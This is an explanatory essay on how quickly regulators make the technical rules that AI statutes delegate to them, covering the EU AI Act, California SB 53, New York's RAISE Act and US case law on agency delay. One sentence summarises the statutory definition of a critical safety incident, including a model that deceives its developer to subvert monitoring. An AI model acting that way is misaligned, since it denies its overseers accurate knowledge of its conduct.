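# How quickly regulators act when legislatures leave technical decisions about AI models to them

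## How technical decisions about AI models reach a regulator

Legislatures that regulate artificial intelligence usually settle some questions in the statute and give a regulator the power to decide others, which lawyers call a delegation. The regulator may be a national agency, the European Commission or a small office inside a state department. It then issues technical rules to fill in the statute's details. These rules may be regulations, standards, codes of practice or guidelines. Firms often cannot tell from the statute alone what tests would satisfy it, or even whether it covers a given model, so much of the law's practical effect depends on when the regulator acts.

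Recent laws that leave technical decisions about AI models to regulators concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers now release new frontier models every few weeks, while a regulator can take months or years to make a single rule. This difference in speed puts an unusual strain on delegation, an old practice that is common in the regulation of drugs, pesticides and aircraft.

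### Why legislatures delegate

The usual case for delegation is that agencies have more expertise and flexibility than legislatures. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, makes that case for frontier models. A bill can be blocked at more points than an agency rule, so agencies can make more rules, in more detail, and revise them more often. Agency staff can also specialise, whereas a congressional office has to deal with whatever comes before Congress. Statutes also have advantages, since an elected body has voted for them and they are immune to several legal challenges that could defeat a regulation. Many federal schemes therefore combine a general definition in the statute with a detailed one in a regulation. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining "Frontier AI"*, give the example of US pesticide law, under which a "pest" includes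 any organism that the head of the agency declares to be one.

Political scientists add that legislators may also delegate to avoid blame. A legislator who leaves a contested number to an agency can claim credit for the law and fault the agency for the number, whatever it turns out to be. This motive is hard to document for any one statute, and it cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the texts of the AI laws. It would matter for speed, because legislators who delegated to avoid a decision have little reason to press the regulator for one.

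A delegation is mandatory if the regulator "shall" or "must" make a rule, and permissive if the regulator "may" make one. The California Legislature's frontier-AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), uses both kinds of wording. The state's Office of Emergency Services "may" adopt regulations that let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own. If the federal rule stops being equivalent, the office "shall" revoke the regulation.

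### What somebody has to decide

The first decision is which models a law covers, since its other duties apply only to those models. Most frontier-AI laws set a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations in training above which the law applies. The EU AI Act of 2024 uses 10^25 operations, and California and New York use 10^26, ten times as many. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and an outsider can check it. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so the threshold can become a worse measure of risk as training methods improve. A definition based on capabilities avoids this problem but is hard to apply, because good benchmarks are difficult to build and, in general, nobody can measure what a model can do until its developer has trained it.

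The required tests are less settled. The EU Act covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which the regulator evaluates with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", but someone still has to choose those tools. California and New York leave most of that choice to developers. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) gave New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act its final form. Under that bill and SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write and publish a safety framework under ten headings set by the legislatures. These include the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

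The American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, which Illinois has also taken, arguing that AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". The approach removes one source of delay, because developers need not wait for an agency to specify tests, but it also lets them choose how demanding their own thresholds are.

California and New York both require developers to report a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition concerns death, injury or the arrival of a catastrophe, which are fairly easy to recognise. It is much harder to recognise the remaining kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Neither legislature specified a measure for "materially", so the developer has to make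 the first judgement. In New York it has 72 hours from forming a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and in California it has 15 days from discovering one. New York's regulator could clarify the phrase by rule, but California's SB 53 does not expressly give the Office of Emergency Services the power to do the same.

### From statute to technical rule

A US federal agency's default route is notice-and-comment rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and gives the public time to comment. It must then respond to the comments and publish a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, also reviews the costs and benefits of economically significant rules and coordinates with other agencies.

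An agency can skip some rulemaking steps for "good cause" if the ordinary procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China. Van Arsdale and Frazier describe a more routine use, in which an agency for decades issued weekly limits on the volume of agricultural goods without the usual notice because it could not predict markets and weather a month ahead. A regulator of frontier models might make a similar argument, but it is unclear whether a court would accept it. Congress can also authorise interim final rules, which an agency issues before taking comments.

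A federal agency can adopt an outside body's technical standard in a regulation, but it must specify which version. If the outside body later revises the standard, the old version still applies until the agency amends the regulation. Congress, however, can tie a statute to future versions of a standard, as it did when it defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia. The federal body most involved in standards for frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests models by agreement with their developers and works on voluntary standards.

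The European Commission is the European Union's main regulator of general-purpose AI models, and its European AI Office supervises their developers and monitors the technology. The Commission's strongest instrument is the delegated act, which amends or supplements parts of the legislation. After adopting one, the Commission notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Under *Article 97* of the AI Act, the delegated act enters into force only if neither institution objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. The wait ends early if both tell the Commission they will not object. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 97*, the power to amend the compute threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension.

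The timing of other European instruments depends on people outside the Commission. The Commission requests harmonised standards from the European standards bodies, whose expert committees draft them. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The AI Act also provides for a code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the code in a process that the AI Office convened and developers took part in. Developers can rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Both the standards and the code were delayed.

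Guidelines are simpler, since the European Commission can issue them without the consent of Parliament or the Council, and they do not bind the courts. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists guidelines on prohibited practices and on what counts as an AI system. A further set, from July 2025, covers general-purpose models, including how a developer can contest a model's classification under the compute threshold.

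State offices work on a smaller scale. New York put its law under the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banking and insurance. DIGIT can adopt rules "as needed" and consider further reporting requirements, but the law does not require it to do either. The department has already settled one small detail through guidance. Large developers must send DIGIT summaries of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models "every three months", or on another agreed schedule. The National Law Review reports that the department has set the deadline for each summary at 30 days after the end of the quarter. It issued this guidance before the law's effective date of 1 January 2027.

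### Where each law puts the threshold

The definition of a covered model shows how much the choice of route to a regulator matters. California considered one design in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. President Biden used another in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

| Measure | Starting figure | What has to happen before the figure changes |
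|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission judges a change necessary and adopts a delegated act; Parliament and the Council do not object |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The Legislature passes a new law, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | The Legislature passes a new law, with any advice DIGIT chooses to give in its yearly reports from 2028 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, with a training cost above $100 million | From 2027, a state agency adopts a regulation with a new compute figure |
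| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | The Commerce Department issues its own technical definition |

In the EU, a model that crosses the 10^25 threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer has two weeks to notify the AI Office and can argue that the model is an exception, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Under *Article 52*, as published online by the European Commission, the Commission can also designate an individual model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria such as the number of users. It therefore doesn't need to set a new threshold before designating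 a powerful model that falls below 10^25.

The EU legislature left open when the threshold itself should change. In the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, states more loosely that the Commission "may" update the threshold. Article 51's wording is mandatory, but it sets no date and the Commission itself judges when a change is necessary, so it would be difficult to show that the Commission was late. The risk of delay comes mainly from that judgement, and scrutiny by Parliament and the Council adds months.

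The California Legislature kept the power to change the threshold it uses to define a frontier model, 10^26 computing operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department must consider international and federal thresholds and the views of outside groups, and prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know early whether the law covers it. Even if the department reports on time, the threshold will stay the same unless the Legislature changes it.

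DIGIT in New York probably has no power over the figure either. A regulation generally cannot override a statutory definition, although it can clarify one, for instance by specifying how developers should count operations used in fine-tuning. The risk of delay is therefore almost entirely in the legislature, which can act quickly when there is political agreement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original RAISE Act paired 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, and that the final version adopted California's definition instead. A senator introduced the amending bill on 8 January 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Eleven weeks is fast, but the governor and legislative leaders had reached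 their deal before the bill was introduced, an advantage that a contested change would not have.

SB 1047 would have relied on an agency to update its definition of the models it covered, but it limited the effect of any delay. If the Government Operations Agency had adopted no regulation by 1 January 2027, the original definition would have stayed in force until it did. Executive Order 14110 also set an interim compute figure, so developers would have had a usable rule however long the Commerce Department took to replace it. Commerce could choose any "set of technical conditions", while the Californian agency could have changed only the compute figures, as the statute fixed the cost test. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 wanted other metrics to be available too, because without them the bill might in time have covered routine models and missed smaller, more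 efficient ones with worrying capabilities.

### Legal limits on delegating the definition

A legislature cannot always give the regulator full discretion. The EU treaties require the legislature to decide the essential elements of a law and allow delegated acts only for the rest. In US federal law, the courts set the limits, which have conflicting effects.

Until 2024, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now follow an agency's reading only as far as it persuades them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small,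 but a court upheld the rule in 2011 because the statute was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. The rule would be less secure today because Congress never expressly told the department to define the term.

An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If Congress enacted that wording without naming an agency to convert it into a compute figure for each later year, developers could challenge any figure an agency chose. Congress can avoid this problem by expressly authorising an agency to set the figure. But if the agency's authority covered only the compute figure, it might be unable to respond if a new kind of system became dangerous with very little compute.

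A very broad authorisation can be challenged under two constitutional doctrines. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is lenient. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935, and it kept the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in 2025. The major questions doctrine is the more serious obstacle. Under it, courts will not read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised it. Suppose an agency had set compute thresholds for ten years under a general power to define frontier models, and then added a capability test to cover a new and valuable type of system. A sceptical court could hold that Congress had never clearly approved so large an extension.

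*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could require approval for the release of AI models, and that rulemaking might still be too slow for the technology. The threat of litigation may slow rulemaking further, because an agency that expects a lawsuit over its definitions has reason to regulate more cautiously, even if it would win.

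## What it means for a regulator to be late

A regulator can miss a date in a statute and still leave firms plenty of time to comply. It can also meet the date with a rule about systems that nobody builds any more. People who call a regulator late may mean any of four things:

- It has passed a statutory deadline, a date by which the legislature required it to act.
- It has delayed unreasonably in the legal sense, so that a court could order it to act even if the legislature set no date.
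- It has acted too late for firms to prepare before their duties apply.
- It has acted too late for the technology, which has moved on from the systems the drafters had in mind.

Lawsuits over a regulator's slowness deal with missed deadlines and unreasonable delay. A developer usually has no claim against a regulator for issuing a rule two weeks before the developer must comply, or for issuing one designed for last year's models.

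### Late by one standard, punctual by another

A missed deadline may reveal little about whether people had time to prepare. In the REAL ID Act of 2005, Congress set 11 May 2008 as the date from which federal agencies could no longer accept driving licences that fell below a new national standard, for example at airports. The Department of Homeland Security postponed enforcement, and *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) gives the newest date as 7 May 2025, 17 years later. Drivers had more than enough time to visit a licensing office, but the delay was a problem for the wider public, whom Congress had wanted to protect quickly from terrorists with fraudulent documents.

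The European Commission published its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models in July 2025. The AI Act set no date for them, so the Commission missed no deadline. But the developers' duties began on 2 August, so a firm that had waited for the guidelines had only weeks to act on them. The Commission could not fine anyone for another year, however.

*Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015) describes a long delay in regulating workers' exposure to hexavalent chromium, a toxic compound in dyes and anti-corrosion coatings. In July 1993, a trade union and the campaign group Public Citizen petitioned the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for an emergency limit on exposure. OSHA refused, promised an ordinary rule and then neglected it. The petitioners sued in 1997 and lost. Public Citizen sued again in 2002 with another union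 and won, and OSHA finished the rule in 2006. This was very late for the workers the rule protected, but the rule was not out of date, because chromium had not changed. A rule specifying how to test a frontier model would probably be obsolete after a wait half as long.

A regulator can meet its deadlines and still be too late for the technology. This may soon happen in California, where the Department of Technology could meet every due date for its yearly advice on the definition of a frontier model, and developers could still replace the models the advice describes before legislators vote on it.

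### What a court counts as unreasonable

The Administrative Procedure Act requires US federal agencies to conclude matters "within a reasonable time" and allows courts to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Congress did not say how long is reasonable. Most courts decide with six considerations from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*, a 1984 decision known as TRAC. The plaintiffs wanted the Federal Communications Commission to determine whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers refunds for unlawful overcharges. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018), a report for members of Congress, lists the considerations, which in plainer words are these:

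- A "rule of reason" governs the time an agency takes.
- If Congress gave a timetable, or some other sign of the speed it expected, that can supply the content of the rule of reason.
- Courts tolerate less delay when human health and welfare are at stake than they do in economic regulation.
- The court should consider how speeding up this action would affect the agency's other priorities.
- It should weigh the nature and extent of the interests that the delay harms.
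- It need not find any impropriety in order to hold that the delay is unreasonable.

The commission had spent five years on the AT&T question. The court still refused to order a decision, mainly because the commission assured it that the matter was now moving quickly.

Judges give the most weight to the length of the delay. They have said that a reasonable time is a matter of "weeks or months, not years", but in practice they often find a delay unreasonable only after two or three years. They allow less time when health is at risk. In 1983, after a three-year delay, an appeals court gave OSHA 30 days to propose a rule on ethylene oxide, a gas that endangered workers and their children. In another case, five months was too long because the agency had already studied the health question thoroughly. Judges nearly always count an agency's other priorities in its favour, since every agency can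 point to something else it has to do.

The chromium litigation shows how much the result can vary for a single rule. In 1998 an appeals court accepted a wait of about five years because the subject was highly technical, the science was uncertain and OSHA had competing work. Four years later the same court no longer accepted the delay. That court's factors differ slightly from those in TRAC but cover many of the same issues. The Congressional Research Service quotes a critic who believes that judges can use the TRAC factors to support almost any conclusion, and the court that devised them has never explained how they relate to one another.

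If Congress ordered a federal safety rule for frontier models without setting a deadline, and someone sued over the delay, the plaintiffs would probably stress the danger to the public. The agency would probably reply that the science of testing models is unsettled, as OSHA did about chromium. A court could easily find a two-year wait reasonable, and by then the agency might be writing tests for models that nobody used anymore.

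When an agency misses a deadline Congress set, the outcome depends on which court hears the case. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the Secretary of the Interior to designate protected habitat for an endangered fish, the Rio Grande silvery minnow. The Secretary blamed a backlog from a 13-month spending moratorium that Congress had imposed. The court replied that it had no discretion to excuse him, because under the Administrative Procedure Act a court "shall" compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld. The Ninth Circuit takes the same view.

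The D.C. Circuit, which decides many of the cases against federal agencies, treats a missed date as only one of the six considerations. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the Food and Drug Administration conceded that it had repeatedly broken a 180-day statutory limit for deciding on generic drugs. The court still declined to order the agency to act faster, because the agency was behind on every application and an order would have moved Barr to the front of the queue and everyone else back one place.

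Sylvester objects that the D.C. Circuit merges two categories that Congress kept separate. On this reading, action past a statutory date is "unlawfully withheld" even if the delay is reasonable. Courts in the circuit answer that another section of the same Act preserves their power to refuse relief on equitable grounds. Sylvester's reading fits the statute's wording better, but it doesn't solve the queue problem, because a court order doesn't give the agency more staff.

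A plaintiff also needs a personal stake. The Supreme Court does not allow people to sue merely because they want the government to obey the law. That could matter for frontier models, whose gravest risks fall on everybody. A citizen who feared a catastrophe might be unable to sue over a missing safety rule, while a developer losing money because of the uncertainty might be able to. Atherley adds that Congress is often the only party harmed by a missed deadline, and in practice it cannot sue the agency.

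All of this is US federal law. State courts would apply their own law to California's Office of Emergency Services or New York's DIGIT, and the European Commission answers to the EU courts.

### Why a court can order a rule but not write it

A successful plaintiff gets a date for the rule but no say in its content. Congress kept this limit when it passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, but the limit is older. Nineteenth-century courts would order an official to perform a duty that left him no choice. Later courts would also order an official to make a decision that required judgement, but would not tell him what to decide. In a 1943 case, Safeway Stores complained that the Office of Price Administration, which ran wartime price controls, had not answered its petitions within the statutory period. The court ordered the head of the office to use his discretion but did not tell him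 how to use it.

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court explained when judges can order an agency to act. Campaigners wanted the Bureau of Land Management to do more to keep off-road vehicles from damaging wild land. The bureau had a general duty to manage the land for several competing uses. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, held that judges can compel only a discrete action that the law requires, such as issuing a rule by a statutory deadline. Congress had left the policy choice of how to balance hikers, wildlife and vehicles to the bureau. Judges who made such choices would be doing the agency's job, usually with less knowledge of the subject.

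If Congress told an agency to specify tests for dangerous capabilities by a certain date and the agency missed it, a judge could order the agency to publish the tests within 90 days. The judge could not choose the capabilities or decide how demanding the tests should be. The agency might comply by issuing a minimal rule, and anyone who thought it inadequate would have to bring a new case.

Gersen and O'Connell (2008) observe in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* that setting a date is essentially the only remedy courts have for delay. Atherley found that agencies met nearly 80% of court-ordered deadlines, and OSHA met both dates in its chromium settlement. However, more than 500 of the nearly 600 court deadlines he counted fell on the Interior Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which have long experience of such orders, so a new AI regulator might respond differently.

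### Why "may" clauses escape review

A delay cannot be unreasonable if the law never required the action. The D.C. Circuit applied this logic in *Anglers Conservation Network v. Pritzker* (2016), in which the plaintiffs wanted federal officials to protect river herring and shad from overfishing. Under the statute, the Secretary of Commerce "may" prepare a plan for a fishery if the regional council fails to submit one in time. The court held that "may" permitted the Secretary to act but did not require her to, so there was no required action for the court to compel.

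Anyone can partly get around this obstacle by petitioning a federal agency to make a rule. The agency must answer within a reasonable time, even if the rule itself is optional, and a court can compel it to answer. But the agency can deny the petition, and courts review denials with great deference.

Some legal wording is harder to classify. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department began to review its environmental procedures for offshore drilling, then did nothing visible for more than six years. The law required it to "continue to review" the procedures and revise them "as necessary". In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Zinke*, a court found that this wording didn't require the department to ever finish its review.

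The Ninth Circuit took a stricter view in *In re A Community Voice* (2017), a case about the EPA's standards for lead in household dust. The agency issued the standards in 2001. In 2009 it granted a petition to update them, because newer evidence showed that lead was more dangerous to children than scientists had thought, and then took no action for eight years. The statute provided only that the standards "may be amended from time to time as necessary". But Congress had also declared that it wanted to eliminate lead-paint hazards "as expeditiously as possible", and the court read the two provisions together as a continuing duty to update the standards.

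The European Commission's duty to amend the AI Act's thresholds "when necessary" has a similar structure. American precedents do not bind EU judges, but the two cases suggest that a law's declared purpose could matter as much as the verb it uses. New York's DIGIT has the power to make rules but no obligation to use it. If it never does, it will have missed no deadline, and if state judges reason as the federal ones did in *Anglers*, it will not have delayed unreasonably, though developers who wanted clearer rules might still call it late.

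### How much difference the wording makes

In *Handmaidens of the Legislature*, Haeder and Yackee (2022) compared how quickly the US Interior Department drafted rules when a law required them and when it only allowed them. They studied 348 laws from 1950 to 1987 that gave new rulemaking power to the department, whose agencies deal with subjects as varied as mining, endangered species and health care for Native American tribes. For each law, they counted the days until the first draft rule that cited it as authority. Of the laws, 69 contained a mandatory delegation ("shall") and 279 a permissive one ("may").

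Almost 50% of the mandatory delegations led to a draft within a year, while fewer than 20% of the permissive ones had done so after two years. After four years the shares were about 60% and 25%, so the department still had no draft for about 40% of the delegations on which Congress had required it to act.

The gap remained when Haeder and Yackee controlled for other influences, including statutory deadlines, the length of the law and the number of congressional hearings on it. Drafts under mandatory delegations came faster still when Congress showed continued interest, for instance by holding hearings before and after the law passed. Under permissive delegations, the department's staffing and workload had more influence. Whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency when the law passed made no detectable difference.

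The wording may not have caused the whole gap. Congress might write "shall" when it cares most about a rule or expects it to be simple, and statistical controls can't fully account for that. The study also covers only one department, in a period that ended before the web existed, and follows rules only as far as the draft. Still, it is the most direct evidence available on whether agencies move faster when a legislature orders them to make a rule.

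The data came from an earlier project, reported in Yackee and Yackee's *From Legislation to Regulation* (2016). That paper counted delegations as permissive even when the statute says an official "shall" make a rule, if the duty applies only when the official believes that certain circumstances hold, because the official can avoid the duty by not forming the belief. By that test, the Commission's power to change the AI Act's compute threshold is also permissive, despite the word "shall", because the Commission judges when a change has become necessary.

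### Rules that never appear

The average time a regulator takes to issue a rule can leave out the slowest cases, because it counts only finished rules. Suppose a legislature passes ten laws, each calling for a technical rule. Ten years later the regulator has issued four of the rules, after one, one, two and four years. The finished rules took two years on average, but six of the laws still have no rule. If the regulator had abandoned the rule that took four years, the average would have fallen to 16 months, and its record would look better even though it had done less.

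Yackee and Yackee followed 390 laws and found that fewer than half had led to binding rules. They found a median time of 1.7 years from a law to a proposed rule, but that figure can include only the laws that led to a proposal. About a fifth of the proposals never became final, so studies that measure the time from proposal to final rule leave those out as well.

A missing rule also doesn't always mean that the regulator refused to act. If a law passed in 1987, regulators had only three years to write a draft before the data ended in 1990, and they might have published one in 1991. Statisticians call such a case censored. Haeder and Yackee counted each law as still waiting for as long as they could follow it, then estimated what share of laws had no draft after one year, two years and so on. They therefore report shares rather than averages. Three-quarters of the laws with permissive delegations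 still had no draft after four years, so the median wait was not reached in that time.

Anyone who measures the speed of AI regulators will have to choose whether to count unfinished work. If the average covers only completed work, a new office that issues two easy pieces of guidance in its first year and never writes the hard definitions will appear fast.

### Counting missed deadlines

Atherley compiled the most widely repeated count of missed deadlines from the government's regularly published agenda of forthcoming rules. He found more than 4,320 statutory deadlines across 58 agencies from 1995 to 2014, but only 2,684 had usable information on whether the agency had complied. Agencies met 47.4% of those and missed the other 52.6%, or about 1,410, although Atherley puts the number at "nearly 1,300" in his conclusion. The claim that agencies missed more than half of their deadlines is true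 of the usable cases, but nobody knows whether agencies did better or worse on the rest.

In one study, the share of deadlines that agencies met ranged from more than 70% in 2000 to less than 35% in 2011, when a large batch of complex rules on health insurance and banking fell due. These figures are generous to the agencies, because the study counted temporary rules as finished and assumed compliance when a date was vague. Gersen and O'Connell, who studied rulemakings from 1988 to 2003, found that agencies met only 27% of their deadlines. The two studies cover different years and actions, so the difference does not show that agencies improved.

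A count of missed deadlines treats a rule that is one day late the same as one that is ten years late. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu 2025) cites the average overrun in Gersen and O'Connell's data as 386 days, or 508 days for significant actions. An overrun can't be calculated until the agency finishes the rule, so these averages leave out some of the worst delays.

A missed deadline also does not show who was at fault. Mastrodimos (2023), in *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*, describes how Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to decide whether the Department of Energy could build a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The department applied in 2008, and Congress then repeatedly failed to fund the work. By 2012 the department had about $25 million left for a process it expected to cost $14 million a month. The commission inevitably missed its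 deadline. The evidence is mixed on whether deadlines make agencies faster at all.

### A rulemaking measured in model releases

According to the Congressional Research Service, the average US rulemaking takes between one and two years. The midpoint of 18 months is useful for comparing the speed of regulators and AI developers, since progress in AI can also be measured in months.

One measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model. The lead on the index changed 17 times in about 28 months to June 2026, roughly once every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 11 times during an 18-month rulemaking.

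Another measure is the task horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months (2^4.5). A regulator that takes that long to finalize a rule might propose it when the best models can handle a one-hour task and issue it when they can handle a 23-hour task. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, so the table also gives the growth for a doubling time of seven months.

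| Length of rulemaking | Changes of leader | Growth in task horizon, doubling every four months | Growth in task horizon, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7 | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| 18 months | 11 | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 months | 15 | 64-fold | 11-fold |

Eighteen months may be too short for a complex rule. It is based on averages that generally count from the date the agency publishes its proposal, and drafting the proposal can take years. Times also vary widely around those averages. In one study that the Congressional Research Service cites, agencies finished half of their rules within 13 months, but a quarter took 41 months or longer. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* also reports a median of 13 months (401 days). Excluding the 22 rules that agencies issued without a proposal raises it to 440 days. In the same data, four OSHA rules took a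 decade on average.

Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* finds that economically significant rules took 4.4 years on average when the agency first published an advance notice. Public Citizen campaigns for faster regulation and chose a slow category of rules. But a federal rule on testing frontier models might well belong in that category, because it would be costly, contested and new to the agency.

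In other ways the comparison makes regulators look slower than they are. A new leader on the index may be only slightly better than the old one, and no more dangerous. Older models also stay in use after a better one appears, so a rule that suits them still does some good. And an agency can adjust its draft as new models arrive.

The comparison also leaves out rules that do not depend on any particular model. New York's 72-hour limit for reporting a critical safety incident will work as well for a model released in 2028 as for one released today, and so will a duty to publish a safety framework. If a regulator takes 18 months to write an incident-reporting form, developers will still be able to use it. A list of required benchmarks becomes outdated much more easily, because once every leading model gets nearly full marks, a regulator can no longer use those tests to tell which models are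 more capable or more dangerous.

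## Delay caused by procedure and delay chosen by the regulator

A technical rule can come late because the steps for making it take a long time, or because the regulator prefers to wait. A legislature can speed up a slow procedure by cutting steps or authorising interim rules, but this does little to hurry a reluctant regulator. A deadline puts pressure on such a regulator, but it may push a willing but overworked one into careless work.

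### The claim that procedure has ossified rulemaking

A US federal agency must get an important rule through White House review twice, before it publishes the proposal and before it publishes the final version. If the rule is likely to have an effect of $100 million a year or more, the agency must also prepare an economic analysis. The agency then has to send the final rule to both houses of Congress, and opponents can sue.

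Many scholars of administrative law believe that such requirements have "ossified" rulemaking. Thomas McGarity, a law professor, made the best-known case for this view in a 1992 article. In his account, agencies made rules fairly efficiently until the mid-1970s. Congress, the White House and the courts then competed to control them, and each added requirements until agencies took far too long to make rules or avoided making them at all. The Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification* notes that McGarity also claimed agencies had turned to other ways of setting policy. An AI regulator that issued only guidance might be avoiding rulemaking requirements, or it might prefer guidance because it is easy to revise.

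In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) tested the claim on every notice-and-comment rule that Interior Department agencies proposed or issued from 1950 to 1990, comparing the years up to 1975 with the supposedly ossified years that followed. They describe the evidence for ossification as "mixed at best". In the later period the agencies still issued historically large numbers of rules, and did so relatively quickly. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might even make rules faster, though the effect could fade or reverse as a proposal aged.

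Extra paperwork is unlikely to make an agency quicker. If the rules that face the most scrutiny are finished sooner, the reason may be that agencies put their best people on them. The choice of rules can also make a procedure appear to cause delay. In Public Citizen's data, economically significant rules generally took about two and a half years, but much longer when the agency began with an advance notice. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that this difference doesn't show whether the notice slows a rule down or whether agencies use notices for rules that are already unusually complicated or contentious.

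A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend scholarship, lists several other studies that give the ossification thesis little support. In 1992 Kerwin and Furlong examined 150 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and found barely any association between White House review and how long a rule took. In 2002 Stuart Shapiro compared states with different procedural hurdles and found that partisan politics, rather than the procedures, affected the pace of rulemaking.

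Richard Pierce, one of the scholars who had developed the thesis, replied to the 2012 study in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He argued that nobody can call rulemaking fast or slow without a baseline, and he suggested two. One was whether agencies meet their statutory deadlines, which they rarely do. The other was the opinion of people who know the agencies well, many of whom consider ossification a serious problem. Neither baseline shows what causes the delay. An agency that was stalling would also miss its deadlines, and specialists may remember slow rules better than fast ones.

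Procedure probably does not slow most rules very much. The evidence is weaker for costly and contested rules, such as a federal rule on testing frontier models, because an average for a whole department can hide how long those rules take.

State regulators may find it easier to issue rules. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) reports a survey of 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states and concludes that state agencies issue numerous rules despite facing many of the same constraints. This is mildly encouraging for California and New York, but the leaders were describing their own agencies and may have judged them too favorably.

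### Delay that legislators build in

Legislators may want some of the delay. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987), in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, start from the premise that it is hard to supervise an agency that knows more than its supervisors. Legislators can punish the agency after a decision they dislike, but by then some people will be benefiting from the decision and will fight to keep it. Procedure lets legislators step in earlier. If the agency has to announce its plans, take comments and compile a record before it decides, the groups with something to lose have time to alert legislators, who can then put pressure on the agency without having to watch it constantly. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast add that legislators can design a procedure to help groups they favour, for example by choosing who must prove what.

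The EU AI Act deliberately delays changes to its compute threshold by giving Parliament and the Council months to object. Without this wait, the Commission could act faster, but the legislature would lose its chance to stop a change it opposed. When a legislature complains that a regulator is slow, the delay may therefore come from a safeguard the legislature created for itself.

It is hard to prove that legislators intended any particular procedure to serve this purpose. Consultation also makes rules fairer and better informed, and a legislator could support it for those reasons alone. The theory explains why legislatures so often leave slow procedures in place, but inertia would explain that too.

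### Pressure from industry

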